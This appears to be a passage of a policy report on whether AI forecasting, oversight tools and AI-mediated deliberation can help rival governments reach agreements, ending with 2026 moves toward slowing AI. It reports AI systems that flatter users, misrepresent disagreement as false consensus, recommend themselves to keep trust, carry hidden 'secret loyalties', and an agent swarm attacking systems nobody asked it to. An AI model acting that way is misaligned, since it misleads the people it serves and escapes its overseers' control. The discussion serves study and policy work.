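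The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of these questions with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a school test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Vivalt compared this with predicting the average effect found in the other papers, which gave a median error of 0.082. The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

All these results are for AI working alone, but a leader has to combine a forecast with his own opinion. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why the assistance helped.

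A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone was less encouraging. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) reports that it found people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, with the losses mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. The two findings are compatible. If a person working alone gets 60 questions right out of 100 and an AI gets 80, a team that gets 70 does better than the person but worse than the AI. The chip traders who often changed or ignored their advisor's proposals seem to have lost some of its benefit in this way.

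Conditional and causal forecasts matter especially for agreements, and AI has not yet been shown to be good at either. A government deciding whether to slow down needs a conditional forecast of what its rival will do if it does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. They are also trying out causal forecasts on a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real treaty.

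The other weak spot is AI progress itself. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it then did. This is a problem for the argument from unforced errors, because leaders were supposed to see the speed and danger of AI more clearly. A leader who had relied on the best available forecasts would have been too complacent about the speed.

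Leaders may need an explanation of their situation more than a more accurate probability. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on Britain's response to COVID-19. Story said that the prime minister's adviser, Dominic Cummings, told him that some of the most useful material he circulated in government explained what was generally going on, which helped officials think about their options. An AI adviser that explains how a race could go wrong might likewise help a president more than one that puts the danger at 14%.

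### Whether officials act on evidence

Vivalt (2025), in *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*, argues that evidence-based policy requires evidence, the ability to interpret it, and the willingness and capacity to act on it. AI forecasts mainly supply the evidence. Experiments with real officials give some idea of how much of its value is lost when they interpret it and decide whether to act on it.

One of the most encouraging results comes from *How Research Affects Policy*, a 2021 study of Brazilian municipalities by Hjort and colleagues. Mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10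 percentage points. In the earlier model of agreements, where principals were willing to sign in only a tenth of disputes, a ten-point rise in willingness would double the number of agreements. But leaders may be harder to persuade to settle than to send reminder letters, which are cheap, bring in money and don't require conceding anything to a rival.

Officials also misread evidence in ways that could make bargaining harder. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who run aid programs. Each person estimated how likely a school program was to have various effects, saw hypothetical study results, and then estimated again. One result was two percentage points better or worse than the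 person had predicted.

The researchers compared the answers with those of an ideal reasoner, who would revise an estimate by this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

The weight *k* is larger when the person was unsure at first and smaller when the study is imprecise. Someone who expects a gain of 2 points and trusts the study as much as their own guess has a *k* of 1/2. They should raise their estimate to 3 if the study reports 4, and lower it to 1 if the study reports 0.

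Participants changed their views more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. By the paper's estimate, these habits could lead people to expect almost 10% more from a program than an ideal reasoner would. The range that people were 95% sure contained the true effect was also 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programs.

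If leaders treat military intelligence in the same way, sharing it may not bring their estimates closer together. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.5 and read the same two reports. One report should raise the estimate of A's chance by 0.2 and the other should lower it by 0.2, so together they should cancel out. But if each side counts good news in full and bad news at half, A ends up at 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6. B also ends up at 0.6, because what is bad for A is good for B. Each now demands 0.5, and the bargaining range has shrunk from 0.2 to zero. A briefing would have to correct how leaders read the evidence as well as provide it.

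It seems possible, to some extent, to improve how people judge evidence. Vivalt and Coville found that people judged a study's precision better when they saw its sample size instead of a statistical range. Other experiments they review had some success with training officials in statistics, giving them decision aids and having them discuss the evidence together. Evidence also affected how participants divided real money among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Vivalt reports that they gave more to cash transfers after seeing a larger estimated effect, and less when the estimate was less certain.

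Officials respond much more to what a study found than to how good the study was. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of invented programs and asked which, if any, they would recommend. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with no effect. Replacing a focus group with a randomized experiment added only 2.2 points, which could easily have been chance. Officials even rated a study as more rigorous when its results were more impressive. A favorable political climate added 8.9 points compared with an unfavorable one. Fewer than 1% of the officials contacted took part, and most were managers or staff, so elected leaders may well behave differently.

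Who gives the advice also matters. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policy professionals to choose between programs to raise school enrollment. Policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program, although the sample was small and this figure is uncertain. Many real programs raise enrollment by less than that. Leaders may therefore side with a trusted aide who disagrees with a foreign AI system, however accurate the system is.

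Learning that a policy doesn't work can make officials less interested in running experiments. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) starts with an email trial in Illinois that reached 734,070 people. Small financial rewards did not persuade families to open college savings accounts, although several states already offered such rewards. The researchers then asked state officials who run these accounts to predict the result, and told some of them the answer. Those officials had been too optimistic, and they changed their minds. They became less interested in expanding the rewards and more interested in evaluating them again, but they also became less interested in policy experiments in general.

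Changing an official's mind may not change what the office does. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomized trials of their own letters and other messages. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence barely predicted which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent or introduced a new one. The same was true of emails, which cost nothing to send, so the likely explanation is organizational inertia. The 2022 version of the paper adds that both experts and practitioners had overestimated how much the evidence would matter.

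These officials were deciding about school programs and city letters, and they faced no rival. They are still relevant because senior leaders rarely read research themselves and rely on briefings from people like these. But a leader considering a treaty must give something up and risk looking weak, so evidence will probably influence him less. The American cities suggest that evidence can have little effect even when nobody objects.

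### Where feedback is slow

Finnveden anticipated one of the main objections to his argument, which is that AI may become much better at building things than at understanding them, so that dangerous technology arrives before good advice about it. He gave several reasons to expect this. An engineer can usually test quickly whether a design works, and can often describe it with exact mathematics. Someone forecasting the effects of a treaty has to combine messy information from many fields, correct for political bias and then wait years to learn whether the forecast was right.

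One critic thinks AI is already advancing quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, while helping little with philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. He complained that he couldn't give an AI a paper from a field he didn't know and get a trustworthy opinion on whether the paper's conclusions were reasonable.

Forecasting offers a partial answer, because it lets people score strategic reasoning. Finnveden imagined AI systems writing, answering and grading huge numbers of questions about the next day's news. People could then use questions that take up to a year to settle to learn which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate predictions, and apply the lessons to longer forecasts that nobody can check in time. Vivalt's results suggest that the critic is too pessimistic about economics. On the same set of recent papers, the average squared error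 fell from about 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra.

The last step of the plan is much less certain. Methods that predict events six months ahead may not predict whether a treaty will survive ten years and two changes of government. Forethought warns that a tool trained without a reliable way to check its answers might become extremely good at something other than finding the truth, such as producing satisfying explanations. Its users might not notice. This would be worse for leaders than slow progress, because they would trust the tool most on the questions where it was least reliable.

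### Flattering and misleading advice

An AI adviser may also tell a leader what he wants to hear. Developers train models partly on what users like, and users like agreement. Jain argues that the danger is greatest when people disagree about the goals, results take a long time to arrive and mistakes are hard to reverse. In those conditions, a fluent assistant can build a plan on an assumption that nobody has examined. His example is a physics teacher whose AI assistant efficiently writes practice questions for a student. The student gets 85% of them right, so the teacher prepares to move on, but the score is the wrong test because the student still can't explain the law of physics he has been practicing.

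A president who asks for a plan to win an AI race might get similar help. If one flattering adviser tells A that its chance of winning is 0.7 and another tells B that its chance is 0.6, the two sides will be deadlocked as in the first example, and each leader can cite an expert analysis in his favor.

Jain proposes that assistants keep an explicit list of the assumptions behind a decision and mark each one as settled or disputed. The system would block any important action that relies on a disputed assumption unless the user overrides the block, and it would record the override. This might well expose a weak plan, but Jain reports no test of it, and a leader who enjoys flattery could choose a different assistant. People's forecasts still improved in the study of overconfident assistants, which is somewhat reassuring, but being too sure of its own view is a different problem from repeatedly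 confirming the user's.

Other people may try to mislead. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden worried that AI could become much better than people at persuasion, so that people's beliefs depend on who controls the AI. He also worried that people would ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find offensive, and so never discover that some of those views were correct. Forethought adds that an early tool could win wide trust without deserving it, then keep that trust by recommending itself. People who rely on such tools may also gradually lose the ability to notice that the trust is undeserved.

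The proposed remedies include independent tests of how truthful AI systems are, open records of how they reach their conclusions, and laws against paying a developer to make its AI favor someone. Finnveden also pointed to a test in which the models of the time were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. If that advantage lasts, more persuasive AI could improve beliefs on balance. But one test is not much evidence for this, especially since the people with the most to gain from false beliefs will choose which models to use and how to instruct them.

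Access to forecasting tools matters as well as their honesty. Finnveden thought it could be essential that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get powerful ones at about the same time, so that they could check one another. A forecaster that helps only one of two rivals may also make a fight more likely, even if everything it produces is true. A funder who wants more agreements should therefore prefer tools that both sides can use, and be wary of giving one government a private advantage in judging its chances.

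### The wish to know

Perhaps leaders already have better information than they want. On this view, AI can make the truth easier to find, but few leaders want to find it. People who feel threatened often care more about loyalty to their own side than about accuracy, and a leader whose supporters expect victory has little use for a forecast of defeat. The state officials who lost interest in experiments after one disappointing result fit this pattern. *Inaccurate Forecasting of a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports a finding that fits it too. People predicted the outcome of a trial after learning that a pilot had shown no effect, and only those who did not claim expertise in the subject lowered their expectations as they should have.

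Finnveden replies that most people care somewhat about the truth, but not above everything else. Uncertainty lets them believe what they prefer while still thinking of themselves as honest, and stronger evidence makes this harder. The Brazilian mayors who paid for research results clearly wanted to learn something from them. The reply is reasonable for leaders who care somewhat about the truth, but it doesn't apply to one who knowingly profits from a conflict.

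Finnveden also suggested asking early, because people are more willing to support a new way of finding the truth while they still expect it to prove them right. Rivals are well placed to agree early because they are overconfident. If A expects to win with probability 0.7 and B expects to win with probability 0.6, both should welcome a neutral assessment, since each believes it will show the other to be wrong. Before either knows the result, they could choose the forecaster together, agree on what evidence it will see and promise to publish its assessment. At least one will be disappointed, but will find it harder to dismiss a method it helped choose.

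## Institutional checks and AI-assisted public deliberation

A forecast won't sway a leader who knowingly profits from a conflict, because he already knows what it shows. Institutional checks and public deliberation can still affect what he does without changing his mind. A check can expose why he is refusing a deal, delay what he plans to do instead, or overrule him. Deliberation can show a nervous leader that the public would accept a compromise, or make refusing one more politically damaging for a stubborn leader.

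In the dam example, an auditor could disclose the president's shares in the power company, and a court could delay his plans for a second dam. A citizens' panel could recommend selling the water and leave him to explain to voters why he disagreed.

### Overrides and vetoes

The effect of an institutional check on the number of agreements depends on whether the institution can approve a deal without the leader or can only block one. In the earlier model, leaders sign a tenth of the 300 deals available in every 1,000 disputes, which makes 30 agreements. Suppose a parliament would approve 30% of those deals, independently of the leader's decisions. If either can authorize a deal alone, the chance of authorization is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, which makes 111 agreements. If both must approve, the chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which makes 9.

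Many checks on foreign policy are vetoes. The United States Senate can reject a treaty, but it cannot make one that the president refuses to negotiate. In 1919 and 1920 it rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had helped write, and the country never joined the League of Nations. Vetoes favor whatever is already happening, so they can stop a reckless leader from starting a war. They can also stop a cautious leader from slowing down when two countries are already racing to build dangerous technology.

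The figure of 9 is probably too low, because a leader who expects parliament to object will negotiate with its demands in mind. Parliament's demands still narrow the range of possible deals. An honest president of Highland could settle with Delta on any payment between $40 million and $60 million. If Highland's parliament insists on at least $55 million, the range shrinks from $20 million to $5 million. If it insists on at least $65 million, no deal is possible.

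A veto can also make a promise easier to believe. Highland's president would not open the gates on credit unless he was at least 80% sure of being paid. Suppose approval by Delta's parliament raises his confidence from 70% to 85%, because a later government would find it harder to back out. He would then open them.

Research on vetoes mostly finds that they make agreement harder. David Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when more parties can block a settlement. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse found that governments facing more domestic veto players are less likely to form preferential trade agreements. But established democracies have very rarely fought one another. In Jackson and Morelli's model, leaders who share their citizens' losses have less to gain from war, which may be one reason. Scholars disagree about how much of that peace comes from checks and how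 much from trade, alliances or shared values.

None of this research covers arms treaties or AI, but the two effects seem compatible. Vetoes probably prevent some wars and also some agreements. A funder who wants rivals to sign a new agreement should therefore prefer checks that expose a leader's motives or let others act when the leader won't, and be careful about adding bodies that can only veto.

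### Searching an institution's records

Oversight bodies often have the legal power to inspect records but too few people to read them. AI could do much of the reading. One proposal would give AI systems *sandboxed* access, in which they examine the records inside a closed computing environment that releases findings but not the underlying data. This resembles the confidential auditor between rivals, except that the institution answers to the public.

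Proponents cite Britain's Horizon scandal as an example of what such a system might catch. Faults in Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches. BTW Media traces how a disputed balance could lead to a demand for repayment, then to suspicion, prosecution, bankruptcy and public shame. For years the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, although Fujitsu's engineers were recording faults in it.

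An oversight body with sandboxed access might have started with that public claim and required the Post Office and Fujitsu to deposit their fault reports, help-line calls and prosecution files. The AI would have searched these records for conflicts with the claim, such as a branch that reported a software error shortly before the Post Office accused its manager of theft. It would then have ranked the conflicts by seriousness and sent the worst to human investigators. In a more ambitious version, institutions would deposit records continuously, so the system could raise an alarm after the first few cases instead of waiting for a public inquiry.

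The hardest technical requirement is a low rate of false alarms. Suppose an institution deposits a million records and 100 of them reveal wrongdoing. A system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 90 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 112 is real. If it wrongly flags only one innocent record in 10,000, nearly half the flags are real. A dishonest institution could also alter its records before depositing them. Proponents suggest starting with old cases whose documents are already public, such as the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and with inspectors who already have legal access.

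Horizon is also a warning against this kind of oversight. The people who ran the branches suffered because officials trusted a computer's output over their accounts of what had happened. An AI auditor whose flags counted as proof could harm an innocent department or company in the same way. Those it accuses need a chance to respond, and people need to review serious accusations. Someone also has to oversee the auditor, since it would know more than anyone else about the institutions it inspects.

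For agreements, such a tool would mainly be useful for revealing personal gain, such as from the president's shares, or showing that a government privately estimates a danger to be greater than it says publicly. It could not force the president to sell the water, so its effect would depend on whether a court, legislature or electorate acted on the findings.

AI may weaken existing checks on government. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) notes that governments depend partly on soldiers and officials, who can refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. In South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. An AI system that does whatever its principal wants would not refuse, and Forethought warns that even a perfectly aligned system would be catastrophic if its principal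 were staging a coup.

Forethought's proposals for the United States include comprehensive logs of how the government uses AI, automatic warnings to congressional committees when a system behaves suspiciously, and better protection for whistleblowers in national security. It also wants judges and legislators to have good AI of their own. Another proposal is *law-following AI*, which developers would train to obey the law as well as its instructions. Researchers still have to decide which laws it should follow and how it should judge whether an action breaks them. Forethought accepts that some safeguards would slow a government's adoption of AI, and it prefers those that reduce capability only slightly.

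### Hadshar's case for an informed public

Oversight bodies must be willing to use their powers. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that better public understanding would make these bodies more willing to do so. She wrote *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026) in half an hour as a deliberately one-sided reply to skeptics, expecting others to make the opposing case.

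She argues that control of information has often mattered in coups and in the slow decline of democracies, so it will probably matter again, and that AI could make public understanding much better or much worse. If people correctly understood their own interests, a leader would struggle to win a popular or legislative majority for taking more power, unless the change benefited most people. Courts and legislatures also respond to public opinion. A court is more likely to resist an executive order that everyone recognizes as a power grab, and Congress is more likely to vote itself a larger budget if voters see why it needs one.

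Too few people may use tools that check facts or trace where a claim came from. Hadshar accepts that some tools need wide use, but says others would help even if only journalists, lawyers or a few important decision-makers adopted them. She also thinks this work is easier to start than most, because people can build the tools without waiting for new laws.

She considers two ways a leader might succeed despite an informed public. He might become powerful enough to ignore everyone, or he might make a secret deal with powerful companies. In response to the first, she asks why people failed to see it coming and organize against it. That is a fair question if power shifts over several years, but it is less convincing if AI progresses too quickly for institutions to respond. She gave that possibility as a main reason for worry in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours.

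The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, also asked why people wouldn't stop extreme concentration of power, since almost nobody wants it, including most people who are powerful today. Hadshar answered that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and might not cope with a vast AI workforce that serves a few people. She added that elites might be distracted by the threat of war or by unemployment, might not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of power, and in some cases might be bought off. She also said that AI companies and the United States government are already pursuing dominance, though it is far from clear that racing is in their interest.

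Qureshi's third reason for doubt was that people have worried about misinformation with every new technology, yet mostly still get their news from established sources. Hadshar conceded that things might turn out fine, but she worries that people will increasingly rely on AI to decide what deserves their attention, while governments and large companies keep the best models and data for themselves.

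Her case is strongest where a power grab depends on confusion. She notes that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won. Better information could stop that kind of coup directly. It may do less against a leader who captures the courts first. The scholars she cites disagree about what leaders usually attack first, with some finding that it is freedom of expression and others that it is the courts and the police. And even citizens who understand their interests perfectly may each wait for someone else to risk resisting.

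Some checks could move power instead of spreading it. In the interview, Hadshar gave the example of audits for *secret loyalties*, hidden training that makes an AI system serve one person. Such audits could stop a company from staging a coup, but they could also remove a well-meaning company's means of disabling a system that a government is abusing. Government oversight of AI companies also makes a company coup less likely but makes it easier for a government to abuse its power. She leans toward work on public understanding partly because it helps against both dangers.

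Spreading power more widely can make agreement harder. Two dictators might settle a dispute in an afternoon, while two democracies would each need a legislature's consent. But the dictators' deal could be terrible for everyone else. Hadshar worries that a few rulers might one day divide the world's resources among themselves and have AI systems enforce the bargain forever. More agreements are an improvement only if the people who live under them have some say in them.

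### How the Habermas Machine drafts a compromise

Citizens who want to influence a leader need to find out what they agree on. The best-known AI system for this is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind described in 2024. It takes a group's written opinions and looks for a statement that every member can endorse.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the process works in rounds. In the experiments, up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the leading drafts.

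The participants then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce new drafts and ran its simulated election again. The participants then ranked the new drafts and chose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process took about 15 minutes per question.

The Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, helps it find compromises. The method always picks an option that beats every other option head-to-head, if there is one. Suppose the drafts are to lower the voting age, to keep it at 18, or to try 16 in local elections first. Two people prefer lowering it, two prefer keeping it at 18, and all four put the local trial second. A fifth person prefers the trial. The trial comes last on first choices, with one vote, but it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks it.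 Because the method uses only the order of each person's preferences, nobody gains influence by claiming to feel more strongly than everyone else.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterward. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the demographics of the United Kingdom. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the round of criticism gave minorities extra weight.

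The AI's advantage was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, where 50% would mean the AI and the human mediators did equally well. The human mediators were also participants playing a role, not experienced diplomats. Speed may matter more than this difference in quality, since the AI wrote a statement in seconds and the people took several minutes.

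Finding common ground is harder with thousands of people, because a system designed to find wide approval may produce a short statement so bland that nobody objects to it. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the statements in two more stages, first within clusters of tables and then across clusters. People could inspect the result at every stage, but who sat where would affect the outcome. If a simple majority decided every stage, just 216 of the 1,000 people could determine the final statement: six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't use simple majorities, and random seating would make such an extreme case very unlikely, but organizers would still need to check that views held by a minority at every table did not disappear.

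Participants in the experiments also never spoke to one another. Privacy may have made them more candid, but they had little chance to build the trust that can help a compromise last. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes to Volpe the criticism that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. A leader may learn more from a clear account of why citizens disagree than from a sentence most of them can accept.

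### What has followed

Later projects have tried to make deliberation take less effort. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. This could greatly increase the number of people involved, but a representative can change its position without the person it represents hearing why. That weakens one of the main purposes of deliberation, which is to let people hear one another's reasons and perhaps change their minds.

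Governments mostly use AI for simpler jobs. *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, summarizes 50 cases in 22 countries that the foundation studied with the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The most common uses were finding patterns in large numbers of comments, answering questions through chatbots, and translating. These uses can bring more people into a discussion, but the participants and officials still have to find a compromise themselves.

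Citizens have also held ordinary deliberations about AI itself. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use it. According to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for a November 2026 discussion from the American think tank New America, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. The residents do not control whether the county follows the recommendations.

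### From recommendation to decision

That gap between agreement and authorization is the weakest part of the case for deliberation. openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens' assemblies* says authorities too often ignore well-considered recommendations or adopt only the ones they like. Many authorities must reply to an assembly by a deadline, but often nobody monitors what they do next. Griessler (2026) found that citizens' assemblies on climate policy are still unusual in Europe and that governments did not always turn the assemblies' recommendations into policy.

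President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate without filtering them. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, a briefing from the London School of Economics, found that the government carried out 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. The success rate is therefore 20% or 71%, depending on whether modified proposals count. The changes reflected the government's preference for proposals that offered incentives over those that imposed regulations.

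Authorities are more likely to adopt recommendations that are cheap, have outside funding, fit existing practice and already have officials' support, which helps explain such choices. *2025 review*, a survey of German assemblies, reports that the Bavarian town of Kircheseeon planned to carry out almost all of the 73 recommendations its citizens' jury made for the town's future. That is encouraging for local government, but a treaty with a rival is expensive, unfamiliar and likely to face opposition within the government. The overall adoption rate therefore probably overstates how often leaders would accept advice of that kind.

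The best-known success of public deliberation is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which recommended in 2017 that parliament should be able to legalize abortion, an issue politicians had avoided for decades. Parliament then called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in 2018. The assembly could not change the constitution itself, but politicians were willing to act on its advice, and voters made the final decision.

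Britain's climate assembly did much worse. House of Commons committees, rather than the government, commissioned it in 2019. Ecologic Institute's *Lessons learned from Citizens Assemblies in Member States* uses it to warn that recommendations have little chance without enough backing from governments and parliaments. Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, reached a similar conclusion from Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, emphasizing politicians' commitment and strong links between the assembly and their decisions.

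These cases suggest that deliberation works best for a leader who already leans toward compromise but fears the voters. In the earlier example of two rivals contesting a prize, A's leader faced a personal penalty of 0.25 for conceding, which left the two sides 0.05 apart. If a citizens' assembly convinces him that voters would forgive a concession, and the penalty falls to 0.1, A's minimum drops from 0.75 to 0.6. B still needs 0.3, so there is now a bargaining range of 0.1, even though neither side has learned anything new about the other's strength.

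Deliberation might also put pressure on a leader who doesn't want a deal. In a Belgian survey experiment with 3,102 people, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* compared decisions made by elected representatives alone with decisions made after a panel of citizens gave advice. Compared with decisions by representatives alone, political support was higher if the government fully adopted the panel's advice and lower if it did not adopt the advice. This gives a leader some reason to follow the advice, but it gives one who expects unwelcome advice a stronger reason not to convene a panel. A legislature or an independent body may therefore need the power to convene one.

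An assembly in one country also cannot authorize a deal on behalf of a rival country, and its findings could weaken its own country's bargaining position. If Highland publishes a report that its citizens would accept $42 million for the water, Delta will not offer $50 million. The two countries could instead hold parallel assemblies and give both results to a confidential mediator. This would require both governments to let their citizens speak freely, which some rivals would not do.

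### Who takes part, and who writes the summary

Before relying on an assembly's advice, a leader needs to know whether its members resemble the public. Using AI to facilitate the discussion could make them less representative. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were skeptical of AI.

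This could seriously distort an assembly on AI policy. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the public is skeptical of AI, and that 70% of skeptics and 30% of everyone else want to slow its development, so the public is evenly split. If skeptics are half as likely as others to accept an invitation, they make up only a third of the assembly, and support for slowing down falls to about 43%. Balancing the sample demographically might not fix this, because skeptics and enthusiasts may have the same ages and incomes. Organizers could correct it by selecting people partly on their attitude to AI, or by offering a version with a human mediator.

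Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who are less articulate or who don't usually write in standard English. Its simulated election would then count their votes incorrectly. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that language models' summaries often leave out minority views.

The sponsor of a deliberation can also influence it intentionally, by choosing the question, the experts and the software's instructions. A company that pays for public advice on its own products has an interest in which questions the public answers. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design ways for the public to help govern AI. It found that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and encouraged people to try other forms of participation,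 perhaps from outside the technology industry.

In *Capability Is Not Propensity* (August 2026), Shah, Kartik and Karkar tested how easily a user can get an AI system to misrepresent disagreement. They gave seven models ten invented local disputes, including where to put a homeless shelter and how to restrict water use in a drought, each with four groups that had a stake in it. In the first version, the user asked for a strong speech for one side that openly acknowledged another group's main concern. In the second, the user asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less space for opponents. In the third, the user asked the model to make it sound as if reasonable people already agreed.

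Another AI model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved opposing concerns. These are the scores for five of the seven models, along with how often each refused or redirected the request for false consensus:

| Model | Honest advocacy | Pressure to omit | False consensus | Refused or redirected false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 5.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 20% |
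| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0% |
| Gemma 4B | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0% |

Claude Haiku never wrote a false consensus, but it readily left out opponents' concerns when the user merely asked for sharper framing. Without this milder request, it would have scored as almost perfectly safe. Across all seven models, the request to omit lowered the average score by 1.67 points. In a separate keyword count, the share of answers mentioning all four groups fell from 83% to 41%.

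The tests used only ten disputes, all synthetic, and the main judge was itself a Claude model, although a second judge mostly agreed with it. Newer models may also behave differently. The users in the tests were advocates, who may reasonably want a forceful speech, and a neutral mediator would receive different instructions. But an official who wanted an assembly to appear united could easily ask for a short, confident summary with few caveats, and might not consider this manipulation.

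The researchers also tried adding a short instruction to identify everyone affected, preserve their concerns and offer an honest alternative to a manipulative request. It raised GPT-5.4's score under pressure to omit from 3.2 to 4.4, with smaller gains in the open-weight models. This helps only if the sponsor leaves the instruction in place. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) therefore calls for summaries that people can trace back to the original comments and challenge if they feel misrepresented. For an assembly on a treaty, the organizers could let members vote on the final wording and publish how many rejected it and why. A government about to negotiate would then know which concessions its citizens were likely to resist.

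## A test case in agreements to slow AI development

The governments that would have to sign a treaty on slowing AI have only begun to discuss the technology. In the fall of 2026, the head of a leading AI company called for slower progress, and two of his main rivals responded favorably. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks. By early December, none of this had produced an agreement to slow down.

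### From a call to a six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also pointed to an incident involving OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

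Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, the way bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models.

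On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee everyone involved. None of these layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text allows that the measures may eventually become law.

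At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation and announced that Anthropic was slowing down slightly on its own. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

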